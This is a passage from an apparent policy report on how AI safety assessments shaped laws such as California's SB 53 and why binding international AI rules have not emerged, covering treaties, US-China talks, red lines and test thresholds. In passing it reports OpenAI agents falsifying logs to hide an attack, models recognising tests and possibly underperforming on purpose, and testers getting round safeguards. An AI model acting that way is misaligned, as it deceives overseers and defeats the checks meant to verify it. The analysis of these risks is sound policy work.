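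But Wiener needed the signature of Governor Newsom, who had refused to sign SB 1047. The working group gave Newsom the evidence he had asked for, and the group had unusual credibility with sceptics because Li had lobbied against SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* concluded that the group helped lay the groundwork for the law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as building on the group's recommendations, while the group's three leaders said more modestly that it "moves us towards" their principles.

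The group influenced SB 53 directly. The bill's text expanded three weeks after the report and followed its principles closely, although lobbying removed some of what the group had recommended. The report's use may also have been partly symbolic, with Newsom commissioning it to justify a milder law that he already wanted, but that does not explain the bill's expansion or its close match to the report.

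The International Report's influence on SB 53 was partial. The group relied on it and legislators quoted it, but the group's members were experts who already knew much of the research. They might well have reached similar conclusions without the report by citing other sources.

### New York and Illinois

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes SB 53 as mirroring a bill that New York's legislature had already approved and that was awaiting the governor's decision. New York's law, the RAISE Act, therefore cannot simply be a copy of California's. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

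Illinois's SB 315 is stricter than the California law in that it provides for yearly audits. Illinois may not have taken this idea from the California working group, whose advice on audits California's legislators had rejected. In June 2025 the group itself noted that politicians in Illinois and New York were considering bills with published safety protocols and annual outside audits. The idea was therefore circulating before the group finished its report, and the experts may have taken it from the states.

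The similarities between these measures suggest that legislators, campaigners and researchers in several states shared ideas, but they do not show that any of the six bodies in this report changed the New York or Illinois text. The International Report's influence on either text is unproven.

### South Korea, China and India

South Korea hosted the 2024 summit, where two of its companies, Naver and Samsung, signed the commitments. Its parliament passed a general law on AI, the AI Basic Act, in December 2024. The first full edition of the International Report came out a month later, so it cannot have prompted the law. The interim report came out early enough, but the dates alone are weak evidence that anyone used it.

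China is connected to the assessments through people and companies rather than laws. The Chinese company Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments, and the Chinese government nominated an expert to comment on the International Report. Zhipu's signing shows that it was willing to make the same promises as its American competitors, but not that a scientific finding persuaded it or that the Chinese government changed any rule as a result.

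India's clearest link to the report is its technology minister's foreword to the 2026 edition, which expresses interest in if-then commitments. This is conceptual use at most, since a foreword creates no duties. Only a later Indian rule based on the same idea would show that the report had any practical effect.

### Repairs after a test

The effects of the testing institutes are easier to trace, because a tester can report a specific flaw and a company can fix it. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the American centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker could have used them to take over the agent's session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI said it had fixed both within one business day.

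OpenAI also credited the British institute with more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and said it had changed those safeguards in response. Anthropic said the same month that government testers had found a way to get round its safeguards on a wide range of dangerous requests, and that it had redesigned part of the system instead of blocking only that attack.

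These cases easily pass the first two tests, because the companies named the institutes and made the changes after hearing from them. On the third test, the companies' own testers might eventually have found the same flaws, but so might an attacker, and fixing them sooner is a real benefit. The institutes influenced these changes directly, whereas Anthropic trained its new classifier in June 2026 after a discovery by Amazon, and the American centre only tested the result.

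The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from the companies. They choose which repairs to announce and have little reason to publicise warnings they ignored, so the announced repairs do not show how often companies follow the institutes' advice. Each repair also changes only one company's products, whereas a law can apply to many companies.

### The cases compared

The table grades each case. It also includes the British government's response to the institute's letter of November 2026.

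| Case | Source of advice | Cited? | Changed after the advice? | Likely anyway? | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | International Report | No | No sign of it | Yes, for the leading companies | Unproven |
| Seoul commitments | Testing institutes | Only government tests in general | No sign of it | Yes, for the leading companies | Unproven |
| California's SB 53 | State working group | Yes, in the law | Yes, within weeks | Some law, but perhaps later or in a different form | Direct |
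| California's SB 53 | International Report | Yes, in the Assembly's analysis and the group's report | Yes, mainly through the group | Possibly | Partial |
| New York's RAISE Act | International Report | Not established | Not established | Probably | Unproven |
| Illinois's SB 315 | International Report | Not established | Not established | Probably | Unproven |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | International Report | Not established | Not after the first full edition, which came later | Probably | Unproven |
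| Chinese and Indian rules | International Report | Not established | Not established | Unclear | Unproven |
| Repairs to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards | British and American institutes | Yes, by the companies | Yes, in one case within a day | Perhaps, but later | Direct |
| British response of November 2026 | UK institute | Yes, by the Prime Minister | In part | Much of it | Partial |

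## Why the assessments have not yet produced binding international rules

National laws and company frameworks do not apply across borders, but one treaty on AI already exists. On 17 May 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention protects people's rights when governments and companies use AI, but it does not limit the capabilities of the most advanced models.

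### What the convention covers

The Council of Europe's members negotiated the treaty with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. Countries that join must prevent AI systems from undermining democratic institutions and set transparency rules, for example on identifying AI-generated content. These duties apply to public bodies and to companies working on their behalf, according to the Ukrainian legal news site Sud.ua. For other companies, each country can apply the treaty's principles or address the risks another way.

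The convention takes effect about three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three members of the Council of Europe. The United States, Israel, Japan and Canada have signed, according to the Greek site Newsbeast. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted by 455 to 101, with 74 abstentions, for the EU to join, but national governments in the Council of the EU still had to approve this. North Macedonia's government also signed, and then had to work out how to align national law with the convention before ratifying it, according to Meta.mk. Those reports name no country that had completed ratification. A country that has only signed does not yet have to carry out the convention's main duties.

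Even if fully ratified, the convention would place few limits on frontier models. It excludes national defence and lets countries exempt work that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer could therefore train a model that breaks into company networks, keep it for internal use, and have no duty under the treaty to tell anyone. Lawyers might argue that the Hugging Face attack falls under the exception for harmful testing, but that would help only after the attack had happened.

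The treaty's members must consider whether to ban uses of AI that they judge incompatible with human rights. This could in theory cover a dangerous model, but each country makes that judgement for itself. Adding a common threshold would require an amendment, which takes effect only when every member has accepted it. By contrast, members of the ozone treaty can tighten an existing limit with a vote.

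### Rivalry between governments

About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain did not. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit against excessive regulation. The British government gave a different reason, saying that the text was not clear enough about how global governance would work in practice and did not deal properly with national security. The declaration created no legal duties, so the American refusal to sign it is a discouraging sign for a binding treaty.

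The US position has since hardened. In September 2026, a White House official said the United States would press G20 members not to create new bodies to govern AI, according to Stan's *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026). Trump wrote the same month that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", according to Associated Press (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that at a meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

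China is building its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. In July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where it is likely to have its headquarters. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private discussion among policy specialists a few days later. Speakers noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and thought it offered few clear commitments. China presents it mainly as a way to help countries build their own AI capability, so it is not obviously a place to negotiate limits on models.

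The United States leads a separate group, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and works on supply chains for chips and AI. Several people in the same discussion worried that the two groups would encourage countries to see AI governance as a choice between two camps.

Rivals can still agree when they fear the same thing. In 2024 Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. That agreement is a precedent, but it was easy to reach because neither country gave up anything it wanted. With a limit on frontier models, a country could lose its lead. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, points out that China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up, which makes both sides reluctant to slow down.

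### Disagreement about the danger

Trump has called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX", according to Stanciuc. Tanner and colleagues report a milder disagreement in the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, where governments were the only group to put building up countries' AI skills and infrastructure first, while most other groups put safety first. A government with no large data centres may reasonably think that missing out on AI is a bigger danger than losing control of it.

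But governments can agree on a rule about hacking or biological weapons without agreeing about extinction. The American government's conduct also suggests that doubt about the danger is not its main reason for refusing international rules. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to withdraw two models because of a single jailbreak, which an administration that considered such risks imaginary would be unlikely to do. It seems more willing to restrict models on its own than to let other countries share the decision.

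### Secrets

Officials are often least willing to share the findings most likely to persuade a foreign government. The American government never published its technical case against Anthropic's models, and sharing such evidence with China would be harder still. The White House has accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology, and a full account of how a model broke into a network would help an attacker.

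A treaty might need much less than full disclosure. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues describe suggested separating what developers should tell the public from what they should tell only official institutions and evaluators. A government could report that a model had passed an agreed threshold on an agreed test without revealing how, but other governments would have to decide whether to believe the report.

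### Checking compliance

During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents tried to hide what they were doing by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Inspectors normally rely on such logs, so if a model can alter them, an honest company could unknowingly give inspectors false information.

Hardware is easier to find than software. Tanner and colleagues cite the UN panel's figures for the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, in which the United States has about 75% of their computing power and China about 15%. Inspectors would therefore need permission from only two governments to visit the sites that hold around 90% of it.

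Inspectors visiting data centres would learn where developers could train a large model and perhaps how much computing power they had used, but not what the model can do. The owner of a data centre may also not be its user, because companies rent computing power from abroad. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers on 16 November 2026. Inspectors would have to both count the hardware and test the models, and companies and governments would find the tests more intrusive.

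### Who speaks for science

A week after the UN panel released its preliminary report, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues published *The UN scientific panel on AI's preliminary report does not establish its independence*. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating such a panel, so she is unlikely to oppose the idea itself.

Some of the people who assess the evidence also campaign, which adds to such doubts. Bengio has signed public appeals for international limits, and Ressa announced one of them before she became his co-chair on the UN panel. This gives a government that dislikes their findings an easy excuse to ignore them, even though it does not make the assessments wrong.

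Governments can act without a single scientific voice, as they did on ozone. Some of the AI assessments' vocabulary may also have crossed the political divide. Participants quoted anonymously by Tanner and colleagues said that the International Report's categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in Chinese AI law. If they are right, the two countries at least share a way to describe the problem, but that would be weak evidence that the report influenced the content of China's rules.

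### What scientists have asked for

Chinese and Western researchers have discussed limits on AI at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings that began in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they proposed five red lines, or things that no AI system should do or be able to do. Signatories included Bengio and Andrew Yao. The table pairs each red line with evidence from the assessments and company reports.

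| No AI system should... | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Claude models did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks in August 2026, under supervision |
| take actions that unduly increase its power | No agreed measure of "unduly" |
| greatly help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction | In 2025 several developers could not rule out that new models would help novices |
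| be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses | Two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network in every attempt they finished |
| consistently mislead designers or regulators about these abilities | Some models can tell when they are being tested |

The cyber red line is the closest to being crossed and may already have been crossed, but a developer could still argue that its model would fail in an attack on a real company. A red line cannot yet work as a legal limit if developers can dispute in this way whether they have crossed it.

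Participants at later meetings tried to make the idea more practical. In Venice in September 2024, they wanted governments to agree on minimum precautions, including a register of models and "tripwires", or warning signs that trigger action. Developers would have to make a convincing case that any model above a certain level of capability was safe before releasing it. In Shanghai in July 2025, participants called for red lines that others can verify, based on both what a system can do and how likely it is to do it. The likelihood is harder to test because some models can recognise tests.

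*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) was written by more than 100 people from 11 countries and built on the International Report. It sets out a plan for research on how to assess risks, build systems that people can trust, and control them in use, but it does not demand limits. It also argues that even competitors have reasons to share some safety research. Of these statements, it does the most to address the measurement problem that a treaty would face, but it contains no agreement for governments to sign.

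The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which Ressa announced at the UN in September 2025, asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including Bengio and Hinton. The signatories gave examples but left the choice of lines to governments. This made it easier for people with different worries to sign, but it left the hardest negotiation undone. As of early December 2026, governments had not reached such an agreement.

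### From a test result to a duty

A threshold works like the "if-then" commitments some companies have made, except that a treaty would set both the condition and the required response. For example, a treaty could apply the Beijing line on cyberattacks to any model that can take over a standard simulated network on its own in at least half of its attempts. The developer could not release the model until inspectors confirmed that its safeguards block such attacks and that its weights are secure against theft.

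An official tester might run the model 12 times, the number of attempts the UK institute gave GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Twelve successes would be enough to conclude that the model's true success rate is above half, but seven would not, because the true rate could easily be higher or lower than that. The treaty therefore has to specify whether an inconclusive result counts as above or below half.

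If testers must show that the model is above the threshold, using the usual 95% confidence interval, the duty applies only after 10 or more successes. If they must show that it is below the threshold to exempt it, three successes are enough to trigger the duty. The table gives the chance that the duty applies to each of three imaginary models.

| True success rate | Testers must show it is over the line | Testers must show it is under the line |
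|---|---|---|
| 30% (under the line) | Less than 0.1% | 75% |
| 60% (over the line) | 8% | Over 99% |
| 90% (well over the line) | 89% | Over 99% |

Making testers prove danger would let the 60% model through 11 times out of 12. If they had to prove safety instead, the 30% model would be restricted three times out of four, although it is acceptable under the treaty's definition. If testers had time for more attempts, they would make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Negotiators might prefer to lower the line to, say, 20% and accept some unnecessary restrictions, since a delayed release is usually easier to correct than the theft or download of a model.

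The rule could fail before the test begins if the developer hands over a weaker version of the model, so testers would need a legal right of access like the one the EU's evaluators have. During the test, the model might underperform on purpose. A mistake by the testers, like the misconfigured router in Zero Energy, would give the developer good grounds for an appeal.

Next, somebody has to declare that the model has crossed the threshold. If member governments vote on it, the developer's own government will probably argue for leniency. An automatic trigger avoids that, but it makes the decision depend heavily on one test. A sensible compromise would impose the duty automatically for a fixed period, during which a second institute repeats the test.

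The last weakness is that the duty applies only to releases, so it would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The duty would also achieve little if a developer outside the treaty published the weights of an equally capable model. To cover both cases, the rule would have to apply during training and internal use, and members would need a way to put pressure on countries that stayed out, as the ozone treaty did with its trade bans.

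### Washington and Beijing

The most important talks are between the United States and China, which would both have to accept any such rule. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Officials held a first session in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

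Expectations for Xi's visit to Washington later that month were low. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump said before the visit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Yet on 25 September the White House announced that the two countries would hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, which would meet by November, and set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) compares the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American version uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese version uses "AI".

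The Greek technology site InfoCom reported that the channel had no start date and that the governments had not said which incidents it would cover or what information they would share. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents. California already requires this for some incidents, but the reports go to state officials, and the White House Accord is voluntary.

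Experts also differ on what should trigger a warning. Triolo thought one likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face attack would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. A low threshold would produce more false alarms, but it would also give officials practice using the channel before a real emergency.

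The Russian state agency Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that Bessent said in November he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This could connect the dialogue directly to the work of the testing institutes. China is not in their international network, so even an agreement on how to run one cyber test would be new.

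Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, where Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Bessent said they agreed that AI should not take major military actions on its own, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This would go further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. China's official account of the meeting, as Rediff quotes it, mentioned human control but not military decisions.

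A day after opposing global rules, Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", because the technology "may be too super". He gave no details of their contents or when negotiations would begin, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The two positions are compatible if he wants a deal between the two strongest countries without supervision by anyone else. Such a deal could cover most of the world's frontier developers, but other governments would have little say in it and might have no way to check it.

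It is unclear whether the two governments held the follow-up session due by November as a separate meeting or counted the exchanges around Shenzhen as that session. Neither had announced a binding commitment. New American chip restrictions were already straining relations, and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts expected the restrictions to test how long the improvement could last.

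### The G20 in Miami

The G20 leaders are due to meet on 14 and 15 December 2026 at a Miami resort owned by Trump's family, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi are also expected to meet there, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* describes how the United States, as host, has cut the G20's 16 working groups to four tracks and made deregulation and innovation in AI two of the summit's three main subjects.

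Not every member accepts that emphasis. Canada signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with public trust and safety. The chair of the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system, told G20 finance ministers that cyberattacks using AI were the most immediate threat to financial stability. Finance ministries may take that warning more seriously than one about human extinction, and it comes from outside the AI safety field.

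The G20 cannot create binding law, but governments often refer to its agreed wording when they set their own policies, as Stan notes. The wording in Miami matters most for Britain, which takes over the presidency next and hopes to agree the Manchester Compact in November 2027. Burnham has offered Britain as an "honest broker" between the United States, China and the EU. If the leaders endorse American opposition to new institutions, other governments can quote the Miami text against him when he begins that work.
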